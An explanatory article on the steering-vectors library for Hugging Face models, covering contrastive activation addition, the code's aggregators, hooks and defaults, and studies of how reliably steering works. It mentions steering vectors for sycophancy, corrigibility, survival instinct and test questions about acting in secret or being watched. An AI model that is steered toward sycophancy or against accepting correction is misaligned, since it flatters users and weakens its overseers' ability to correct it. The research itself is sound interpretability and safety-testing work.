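# The steering-vectors Python library for Hugging Face language models

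## Steering vectors and the origin of the library

The steering-vectors library is an open-source Python package for changing how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. David Chanin and Daniel Tan wrote it for models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available language models and publishes the code to run them. The package works within PyTorch, the software framework that code is built on. The user supplies pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as honesty, and the package computes a steering vector from the model's internal response to them. This vector is a list of numbers that the package can add to the model's internal state to strengthen or weaken the trait. According to the documentation's home page, *Steering Vectors*, the package supports GPT, LLaMa, Mistral, Gemma, GptNeoX and many other models.

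In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably the technique works. Tan and Chanin were both at University College London at the time.

People usually change a model's behaviour by writing instructions in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further and so changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Steering takes up no room in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It also takes less computing time than fine-tuning. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters took ten minutes on two. They also suggest using steering in safety testing, because if a small change inside a model brings out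 a dangerous behaviour, the same behaviour may turn up in ordinary use.

### Inside a language model

A GPT-style model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of decoder blocks. In each block, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. Each activation holds 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, the model on which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues first tried their version of steering (*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, 2023).

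After the last block, the model converts the last token's activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the model is about 7.4 times (e squared) as likely to write "A". Steering changes activations earlier in the model. Each block's input is the running sum from the blocks before it, so a vector added at block 13 affects every later block and, through them, the logits.

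### Why a behaviour might be a direction

An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and adding a vector moves the point some distance in some direction. Earlier models had directions with a recognisable meaning, though it isn't obvious that any direction should correspond to something like flattery. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Turner and colleagues also point to image generators, where moving the internal state along one direction adds smiles to faces.

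The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues describe it as the claim that each basic feature has a single direction in activation space, the same everywhere, and that adding or subtracting that direction can change what the model does. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on texts like the ones it came from is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, which requires the direction to be the same everywhere. A vector that also worked on quite different prompts would be stronger evidence. Failure on those prompts wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, because the model might represent the concept as a direction that the chosen texts didn't isolate.

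Panickssery and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing the activations of individual tokens with a steering vector for what they call myopic reward, the preference for a smaller benefit now over a larger one later. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later, and the model chose to wait. In its answer, the activations for the tokens about having the cake later pointed away from the vector, while those for the words "just a small one now" pointed along it. So the vector's direction was at least partly related to the meaning of the text.

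### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery and colleagues call their method contrastive activation addition (CAA). The library's documentation illustrates the idea with a multiple-choice question about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever its user believes. The user professes a belief in the healing power of crystals and asks whether the model shares it. Choice (A) is yes, and choice (B) is that there is no evidence that crystals can heal. The positive text is the question and both choices, followed by "Answer: A". The negative text is the same but ends in "Answer: B".

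The model then processes both texts. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the activations for the two texts are identical until the final letter. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one at that letter gives a vector of whatever differs between the two.

The two answers in a pair differ in their letter, A or B, as well as in whether they flatter the user. A single pair can't separate these effects, so CAA averages the difference over many pairs, hundreds in the original work. If the flattering answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the rest, the effect of the letter roughly cancels and the effect of the flattery remains. Tan and colleagues assign the letters at random for this reason.

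Once the model has processed the answer letter, its activations seem to be partly prepared for the explanation that follows. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by choosing an answer for the model and letting it continue writing. The model typically went on to justify that answer. After the letter for the sycophantic answer, it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree.

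That preparation is present only at some depths. When Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations onto two dimensions, points for "A" always separated from points for "B", but separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. It sometimes appeared abruptly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. When they tried steering at every layer, the effects were strongest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

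CAA steers a model by scaling the vector by a multiplier and adding it to the activation of every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier steers in the opposite direction. With the sycophancy vector at layer 13 and a multiplier of 2, Llama 2 7B Chat called a user's proposal to eat only dessert a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. Larger multipliers made the writing worse.

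### Where the method came from

Nishant Subramani and colleagues were already using the term "steering vector" in 2022, for vectors they found by gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical search also used to train neural networks. Each vector required a new search. Turner and colleagues removed the need for one in a paper first titled *Activation Addition*. Their method takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled result to the activations of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, but with the love vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

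A single pair of prompts provides little information for building a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues objected that activation addition didn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and that Turner and colleagues had tried it only on GPT-2-XL. The current version of Turner and colleagues' paper includes experiments on OPT and LLaMA-3, so the second objection no longer holds. In those experiments, activation addition reduced toxic language modestly. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3, with some loss of fluency in both.

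Andy Zou and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* (2023). The term covers attempts to understand and control a neural network through patterns of activity across many of its units. Their paper developed techniques for finding and using directions for concepts such as honesty and emotions, and it already tested averaging the differences between paired texts. CAA added tightly matched multiple-choice pairs, a wider set of behaviours, and a comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Nina Panickssery, CAA's lead author, published the paper under the name Rimsky, so the library's own pages and much of the literature cite it as "Rimsky et al."

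CAA's results on Llama 2 were good for some behaviours and puzzling for others. One test measured the average probability that the 13B chat model gave to the answer matching the target behaviour, over 50 questions not used to make the vector. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change the model, the probability was 0.57 without steering, and it rose to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and fell to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1, as intended. For sycophancy, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.56 with a multiplier of −1, so both adding and subtracting the vector made the model slightly less sycophantic.

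The results were different for free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated for the target behaviour on a ten-point scale. In the 7B model, steering raised the sycophancy score from 0.58 to 1.26 or lowered it to 0.26, as intended, but the refusal score stayed within 0.02 points of 4.6 at every multiplier. Most of the scores moved in the intended direction, but the tables don't quite support Panickssery and colleagues' claim that the vectors raised and lowered the behaviour in all seven categories they tested.

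They also claim that steering does little harm to the model's general abilities, which seems a bit generous. They tested this on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with each question cut down to two options. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 depending on the vector. The lowest figure came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which people would presumably want to do. Guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Most of the other changes were smaller, and several were slight improvements.

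Researchers still use the method and are trying to fix its flaws. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses CAA for steering, with pairs that differ only in the appended answer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) is based on the suspicion that one such vector mixes several concepts, and trains a second network to split a collection of vectors into candidate parts.

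### The package and its releases

The published code for representation engineering and for CAA replaced a model's decoder blocks with custom wrappers that could record and change activations. According to the Steering Vectors *About* page, every new model and every type of layer then needs its own wrapper, and the altered architecture can surprise users who don't know about it. The library instead attaches PyTorch hooks to the existing layers, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

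Other libraries already used hooks. The LessWrong tutorial *Implementing activation steering* describes five ways to steer activations, including hand-written wrappers, bare PyTorch hooks, and the general-purpose libraries TransformerLens and baukit, which both use hooks internally. Chanin replied as chanind, suggesting his own library as an addition. He described it as similar to baukit but meant to work immediately with any Hugging Face language model, and as narrower than some of the alternatives because it does little besides steering vectors.

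According to its *Steering Vectors* page on PyPI, the Python package index, version 0.1.0 of the package was for models "like GPT2, Llama2, GptNeoX". Its sample training data paired plain statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4" with "2 + 2 = 7", so multiple-choice questions were never a requirement. The page for version 0.7.0 cites the CAA and representation engineering papers as background, and in its example the steered model is asked whether crystals have magic healing properties. By version 0.10.1 the page also listed Gemma, Mistral and Pythia and linked to an example notebook. All these versions used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, if they keep the copyright notice.

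Kent Overstreet, the developer of the Linux file system bcachefs, adopted version 0.12.2 of the library in April 2026 as an alternative to his own extraction code, according to his commit log (Overstreet, 2026). He wanted to remove the noise from a plain average of differences, and the library already included other ways of combining activations. He had planned to use four methods but dropped one that version 0.12.2 lacks, and he had to convert the activations to 32-bit numbers before another would run.

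Chanin's PyPI account lists eleven projects, including steering-vectors. Two others also deal with the internals of language models. The sae-lens library is for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large set of simpler features. The linear-relational library looks for linear structure in how a model represents relations between things.

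## One steering run, step by step through the code

A complete run takes about a dozen lines of Python. The one below makes a vector from true and false statements and uses it to steer GPT-2, a small model with 12 decoder blocks. It resembles the example in Steering Vectors' *Basic usage*, which also trains on statements about capital cities and then asks the model about crystals.

```python
from steering_vectors import train_steering_vector
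from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForCausalLM

name = "gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
lm = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)

pairs = [
    ("3 + 5 = 8", "3 + 5 = 9"),
    ("Italy's seat of government is Rome", "Italy's seat of government is Madrid"),
]

vec = train_steering_vector(lm, tok, pairs, layers=[6])

batch = tok("Do crystals have healing powers?", return_tensors="pt")
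with vec.apply(lm, multiplier=2.0):
    out = lm.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=40)
print(tok.decode(out[0]))
```

The positive text comes first in each pair. The library counts blocks from 0, so `layers=[6]` selects the seventh. Steering is on only for the indented line under `with`. Hugging Face's *Text generation* warns that `generate()` stops after 20 tokens by default, so the code sets `max_new_tokens`. Two pairs are enough to show how the code works but far too few for a good vector, since the difference between "Rome" and "Madrid" has as much to do with Italy and Spain as with truth.

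### From texts to a vector

`train_steering_vector()` runs the model on both texts of each pair and keeps the output of each chosen layer at a single token. The `read_token_index` argument selects that token and defaults to −1, the last token. In the second pair above, the last tokens are "Rome" and "Madrid". In the crystal question from the documentation, the last token is the answer letter.

The default reads the last token, which may not be the important one. Panickssery and colleagues put the answer letter in parentheses and read the activation at the letter. If a text ends in "(A)", the last token will usually be the closing parenthesis, so the user needs an index of −2. A full stop at the end of a statement causes the same problem. Its activation still carries some information about the previous word, through attention, but may give a different vector from the one read at that word.

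For each layer, the library then passes all the positive and all the negative activations to the aggregator, which returns one vector. The default aggregator computes the mean difference:

v = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, and pᵢ and nᵢ are the positive and negative activations of pair i. Suppose activations had only two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (2, 0) and (4, 2). Their mean is (3, 1), a vector of length 3.16. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so shuffling the negative texts among the pairs wouldn't change this vector. Closely matched pairs are still useful because they keep irrelevant differences out of the data.

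`pca_aggregator()` uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. PCA normally centres the data first by subtracting the mean, but here the user wants to keep the mean. The library therefore adds the negative of every difference to the list, which makes the mean zero, so centring has no effect. It then picks the sign that points along the original differences on average. For the differences (2, 0) and (4, 2), the result is about (0.92, 0.38), which is 4 degrees away from the mean difference. Ordinary centred PCA would give (0.71, 0.71), about 27 degrees away.

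Centring can do much more damage than that. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a case in another steering library where every pair had the same positive prompt. Centred PCA returned a direction that reflected only the variation among the negative prompts.

According to Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage*, the vector from `pca_aggregator()` always has length 1. In the example, a multiplier of 1 therefore moves an activation by 3.16 with the mean vector but by only 1 with the PCA vector. A user who switches aggregators and keeps the same multiplier may wrongly conclude that PCA found a worse direction.

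On multiple-choice pairs, PCA without centring can find the answer letter instead of the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds (1, 0) to every difference, and the answer letter adds (0, 5) when the positive answer is A and (0, −5) when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the letter cancels in the mean, leaving (1, 0). PCA instead finds the vertical direction, which reflects only the letter, because the differences are largest along it. Pairs of plain statements have no answer letter, but some other irrelevant difference could cause the same problem.

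The third built-in choice, `logistic_aggregator()`, trains a logistic regression classifier to tell positive from negative activations and takes the direction from its weights. Training favors whatever separates the two groups reliably, even by a small gap, so the direction can differ from the mean difference. The size of the weights doesn't measure how far apart the groups are, so the user has to find a suitable multiplier again.

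### Which aggregator to use

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the three approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat, using their own versions of PCA and the classifier. They steered at layer 13, tested seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions, and used separate questions to choose the best multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each method. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA. For survival instinct, it was 62% with the mean difference, 55% with PCA and 43% with the classifier.

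They also proved that if the same vector has to be added to every negative activation, the mean difference brings them closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. This is a standard property of averages and holds for any set of pairs with finite means. But moving activations closer to the positive ones doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour, so I'd put more weight on the test results than on the theorem.

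The comparison is weaker evidence about the library's `pca_aggregator()` than it seems. Im and Li used centred PCA, which on balanced A/B pairs removes what the differences share and may leave little besides the answer letter. Their PCA vectors also had length 1 and a multiplier of at most 3, while the mean difference kept its original length. A second PCA variant, fitted to the activations instead of the differences, scored within half a point of the first on every behaviour, which would make sense if neither vector had much effect. The mean is still the sensible default because it has the best results.

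According to Steering Vectors' *train_steering_vector*, `extract_activations()` returns the positive and negative activations for each layer, and `aggregate_activations()` turns them into vectors. Extraction takes most of the computing time, but users need to do it only once, so they can compare aggregators on their own data without rerunning the model.

### Adding the vector with hooks

Training produces a `SteeringVector` object, which holds one vector for each trained layer and the type of layer it came from. To apply it, the library registers a forward hook on each of those layers. PyTorch calls the hook each time the layer computes an output, and the hook can change that output before the next layer receives it. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes this behavior for a global version of the hook, which runs after every layer of every model and is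 only for debugging and profiling. The steering library uses the version for individual layers.

In Steering Vectors' *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, the hook computes the change to each activation, sets that change to zero for tokens the user has excluded, and adds the result to the original activations in place. Some models' layers return other values along with their activations, and editing in place does not affect those values.

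The alternative to a hook is a wrapper, like the one in *Implementing activation steering*, which puts the original block inside a new object. The block at `model.layers[5]` then moves to `model.layers[5].module`, and any other code that looks for its attention module at the old path fails. A hook avoids this problem, but if you forget to remove it, it keeps steering the model, and nothing in the later code shows that it is still active.

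The `apply()` method deals with this by working as a Python context manager, so it removes the hooks when the `with` block ends, even if the code inside fails. For steering that has to last longer, `patch_activations()` registers the hooks and returns a handle, and the user later calls `handle.remove()` to remove them. The usage guide calls this method `patch()`, but the source code has no method of that name. Calling `patch_activations()` twice without removing the first set of hooks adds the vector twice. Users can also stack hooks on purpose to combine two different vectors, by nesting one `with` block inside another.

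### Finding the right layer

PyTorch gives every layer in a model a name, and different model families use different names. GPT-2's seventh block is `transformer.h.6`, and its attention part is `transformer.h.6.attn`. The library guesses the pattern from the names, which works for most Hugging Face models as long as the names are conventional. When the guess fails, the user can pass a `layer_config`, a dictionary with a template for each type of layer:

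```python
config = {"decoder_block": "transformer.h.{num}"}
```

The library replaces `{num}` with the layer number. It also accepts a function that maps layer numbers to module names. Calling `model.named_modules()` lists the names a model uses.

The `layer_type` argument sets which part of the block the library reads and later steers. The default is `decoder_block`, the output of the whole block. The other options are `self_attn`, `mlp` and two layernorms, which rescale activations before attention and before the MLP. The vector stores its layer type, so a user can't accidentally train on attention outputs and steer the MLP.

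In GPT-2, adding a vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the block's output, because the MLP's output is the last thing added to the residual stream in that block. Training at the two places still gives different vectors. The MLP vector contains only that MLP's contribution to the difference between the texts, while the block vector also includes contributions from earlier blocks. A vector added to the attention output enters the residual stream sooner, so it also affects the input to the MLP in the same block. Adding a vector to a layernorm's output changes the input to the next component, and affects the residual stream only through that component's output.

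### Three ways to change an activation

By default the hook adds the steering vector to the activation, but the user can supply a different operator. The library multiplies the vector v by the multiplier m, then passes the result and the activation h to the operator. The hook adds the operator's output to h. The table shows the results for h = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), where h·v is the dot product.

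| Operator | Change added to h | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (default) | m v | (5, 1) | (7, 1) | (1, 1) |
| `ablation_operator()` | −(h·v / v·v) v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| `ablation_then_addition_operator()` | m v − (h·v / v·v) v | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v. A nonzero multiplier has no effect on ablation, because scaling v changes the formula's numerator and denominator equally. A multiplier of 0 makes the formula divide by zero instead of switching ablation off. Ablation followed by addition gives every activation the same component along v, and the multiplier sets its size.

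The two ablation operators are easy to misread because zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose that along the direction of v, activations average 10 for positive texts and 6 for negative texts, so that v has length 4. Adding v moves a typical negative activation from 6 to 10. Ablation sets it to 0, well below the negative average. Ablation then addition with a multiplier of 1 sets it to 4, still below the negative average, and reaching 10 would take a multiplier of 2.5. It's worth checking where the training activations lie along the vector before using either operator.

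Users can also write their own operators, though the usage guide's sample would fail as printed. It uses a misspelt variable name, and it calls a dot-product function that accepts only single vectors, while the hook supplies activations for a whole batch of texts. A working version of the same idea is:

```python
def remove_direction(h, v):
    along = (h * v).sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    return -along * v / (v * v).sum()
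```

### Defaults that change the result

If the user leaves out `layers`, the library trains a vector for every block and `apply()` adds all of them, whereas CAA steers at only one layer. The additions accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward. If the vector were (3, 1) at each of GPT-2's 12 blocks, the additions alone would shift the final activation by (36, 12), not counting how the blocks respond to them. Each block's vector also includes differences that arose in earlier blocks, so steering at every block counts those differences repeatedly. A multiplier that works at one layer may therefore make the model produce nonsense when applied at all of them.

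Training on every layer is still a convenient way to find the best one. The vectors are stored in an ordinary dictionary, so a user can train once and then build a single-layer vector for each test, for example with `SteeringVector({6: vec.layer_activations[6]})`.

The library also steers every token by default, including those in the prompt. This changes the model's internal representation of the question before it answers, which CAA does not do. Reproducing CAA's published results requires changing both defaults.

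Setting `min_token_index` to the prompt's length, so as to steer only the new tokens, switches steering off completely during ordinary text generation. Hugging Face models normally cache their attention calculations for earlier tokens to avoid repeating them, as Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then each new token in a pass of its own. The hook counts positions within the current pass, so every new token is at position 0. With a 30-token prompt and a minimum index of 30, no token is steered. The code gives no error, so the user may conclude that the vector doesn't work. The setting works as described in the documentation's example, which makes a single pass over a complete text.

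Passing `use_cache=False` to `generate()` fixes the positions, at the cost of reprocessing the whole text for every new token. A faster solution is to keep the cache and steer the last token of each pass:

```python
with vec.apply(lm, min_token_index=None, token_indices=[-1]):
    out = lm.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=40)
```

This changes the last token of the prompt and then each generated token as the model processes it, which is close to CAA. The call has to pass `min_token_index=None` explicitly because `apply()` otherwise sets it to 0, and the library rejects any call that sets both arguments.

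When texts in a batch have different lengths, the shorter ones are padded with filler tokens to make them all equally long. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a shorter text is filler. Language models aren't trained to continue from filler, and Hugging Face's guide shows one continuing "1, 2, 3" with a long string of 3s. For the same reason, *Implementing activation steering* recommends left padding when reading the last token for a steering vector. The library's default training batch size of 1 avoids the issue. Users who raise it for speed can check that a small sample gives nearly the same vector with a batch size of 1 and with the larger size.

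In a batch, a list of token positions applies to every row and counts padding, so position 10 might be part of the question in one text and padding in another. Steering padding does little harm if the model receives the usual attention mask, which makes real tokens ignore padding, but missing the intended token matters. The library also accepts a separate mask of 0s and 1s for each text. This works for a single pass but fails in cached generation, because the mask is still as long as the prompt while the next pass contains only one token. With left padding, `token_indices=[-1]` selects the last token of every text.

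## Tests of how reliably steering vectors work

`train_steering_vector()` returns a vector for any list of text pairs, even if the pairs have nothing in common. The library doesn't check whether the vector produces the intended change in behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this for CAA in a study presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The first CAA results were averages over many questions, but Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately. They found that a vector with a positive average effect can still push the model away from the intended behaviour on many questions.

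### One number for each question

Most of the data came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of more than 100 question sets that a language model wrote to test other models. Each set has 1,000 questions about one trait, such as interest in science. Tan and colleagues picked three sets at random from each category of personality and belief questions and added the sets used in the CAA paper, for a total of 40 datasets. They used 40% of the questions in each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test.

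A typical question quotes a statement about working in secret, asks whether the model would say it, and offers "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The study steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's larger Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

Tan and colleagues subtracted the other answer's logit from the target answer's logit at each of seven multipliers, then fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line is the steerability. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because the target answer becomes less likely as the multiplier rises. The table shows three invented questions, with three multipliers instead of seven for simplicity. The last column gives the probability of the target answer if the model must choose between the two answers.

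| Logit difference at −1, 0 and 1 | Steerability | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | 1.25 | 38%, 62%, 88% |
| 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 | −0.6 | 73%, 60%, 45% |
| −5, −4, −3 | 1.0 | 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7% |

Steering works as intended on the first question. The second is anti-steerable: the model favours the target answer without the vector, and adding the vector makes it favour the other answer. The third has high steerability, but the model still almost never gives the target answer. Steerability measures how far the vector shifts the model, so a user who needs a particular answer also has to check the answers themselves.

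A dataset's steerability is the average slope of its questions. The first two questions together would score 0.325, which looks like a modest success even though steering failed on one of them.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset. In one corrigibility dataset, about accepting a new goal that is neither more nor less dangerous, most questions clustered around a fairly high steerability. In the myopic reward dataset, they formed two separate clusters. In some datasets one cluster was below zero, and in several almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

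A rate near one half is poor, because when answer letters are assigned at random, a vector that only pushed the model towards "A" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half. It would also produce two clusters.

Tan and colleagues therefore checked whether the letter of the target answer predicted steerability, and found that it often did. The vector worked better when the target answer was B in the corrigibility set, and when it was A in a set about whether the model identifies itself as a language model. Where the answers were Yes and No, the models were generally easier to steer towards Yes. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

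This differs from the better-known bias in which a model tends to answer A. A constant bias toward A shifts the logit difference equally at every multiplier, so it doesn't change the slope, and correcting for it wouldn't help. Balancing the training data didn't solve the problem either, perhaps because the model's later blocks respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter the model is about to produce.

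For many behaviours, steering had almost no effect on the median question. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets might be too small or of poor quality, that the model might not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that the model might treat what people regard as one behaviour as several. They ruled out a bad choice of layer, because when they repeated the search over all layers for the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. The overall pattern also held when they changed the range of multipliers.

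### Changed prompts and other models

People will usually want to apply a vector to prompts unlike the ones it came from. To imitate this, the study added instructions for or against the target behaviour. In the dataset about being watched, one version told the model "You believe you are being watched by humans." The instruction either replaced the system message (the standing text that tells a chat model what role to play) or came at the start of the user's message. In the hardest tests, the vector came from prompts with one instruction in the system message, and the test prompts had the opposite instruction in the user's message.

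Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets under the original and changed prompts. The rank correlation between the datasets' steerability under the two sets of prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every dataset's steerability had halved. Steerability did fall on average, more clearly for Qwen.

Tan and colleagues measured the loss by relative steerability, which is a vector's steerability on the new prompts divided by that of a vector made from those prompts. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give a relative steerability of 0.75. It tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, although the correlation was weak (0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen, ignoring the sign). This is a problem for the method because people often want a vector for behaviour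 the model doesn't normally show.

Largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under changed ones. The appendix also reports high correlations for a small Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This seems right, but a dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions about it, and all the models answered the same questions. The correlation therefore can't show whether a dataset is hard to steer because of the behaviour itself or because the questions represent it badly.

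The authors acknowledge that their main analysis covers only two models, that every test is multiple choice, and that they don't fully understand the failures or know how to fix them. They chose multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively, and they rely on earlier findings that the two formats generally agree. But CAA's first sycophancy results looked quite different in the two formats, so the lack of free-text tests is a real gap.

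### How the study relates to the package

The study by Tan and colleagues provides evidence about CAA but doesn't test the code of the steering-vectors library, which they also wrote. They published a repository, steering-bench, with code for searching over layers and testing changed prompts. Its `SteeringHook` component applies vectors through the library. According to the README, however, they simplified this code to make it readable and didn't directly use it to produce the paper's results. Reproducing the plots requires an older codebase.

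The study also used different settings from the library's defaults. It added one vector, at one layer, to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The library steers every layer and every token by default, which could work better or worse, so the published numbers don't apply to those settings.

*Dialz* (2025) lists steering-vectors and repeng as the two existing Python packages for building steering vectors, but it introduces a competing toolkit with its own datasets, scoring and visualisation. Kent Overstreet's script for extracting vectors does use the library. The later studies below are about CAA and related methods, and they are relevant to the package because it computes the same kind of vector.

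### Why some behaviours steer badly

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training activations. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat, again at layer 13, on 36 of the Model-Written Evaluations datasets, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Joschka Braun extended the work in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

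Braun and colleagues found that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. They used a slightly different definition, comparing the logit difference at a multiplier of 1 with the unsteered one instead of fitting a line. For example, a question with logit differences of −1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 has a positive slope of 0.65, but they would count it as anti-steerable because the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between multipliers 0 and 1.

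Braun and colleagues tested whether better training prompts would help. They tried seven kinds, which combined an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors from all seven had a positive effect on average, and no kind was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the kind of prompt, between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable. The vectors often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

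Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences from the individual pairs. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0), which is nearly as long as either difference. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they mostly cancel, so their mean is only (1, 0).

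Braun's thesis shows how much the differences cancel in practice. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. So even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference is about 60 degrees from the steering vector. That is still much closer than chance would produce, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

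The cancelling also makes the vector shorter, so a multiplier of 1 moves the activations less. This may explain some of the low steerability of bad datasets, but it wouldn't explain why so many of their inputs move in the wrong direction.

The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

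Users of the library can compute both measures from the output of `extract_activations()` before steering. A low score is a good reason to distrust a vector, but a high one doesn't guarantee that it works. Even for the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the training prompt.

More agreement between the training differences may not cause better steering. Prompts with instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors didn't steer more reliably. With some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough to give nearly the same vector as the full data for most datasets. Putting the same instruction in front of every positive text probably adds a shared component to every difference, even if that component has little to do with the behaviour. The measures are therefore better for comparing behaviours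 with one kind of prompt than for choosing between kinds of prompt.

Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, and that better training data can't fix this. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Vectors from many kinds of prompt succeeded on the same datasets, but often on different questions within a dataset, and the results for some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated across questions. So the choice of training data does affect which inputs steering fails on. Braun notes that his findings are correlations and come from one model.

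In the thesis, Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative activations, and they separated the groups even in datasets where the steering vector did not. This doesn't show that a better steering direction exists, because he tested the classifiers on the same activations he had trained them on. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random.

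The thesis also gives a rough guide to how many pairs a user needs. For most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95. Less steerable datasets needed more pairs. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the similarities are somewhat higher than they would be with fresh data.

### Free text and comparisons with prompting

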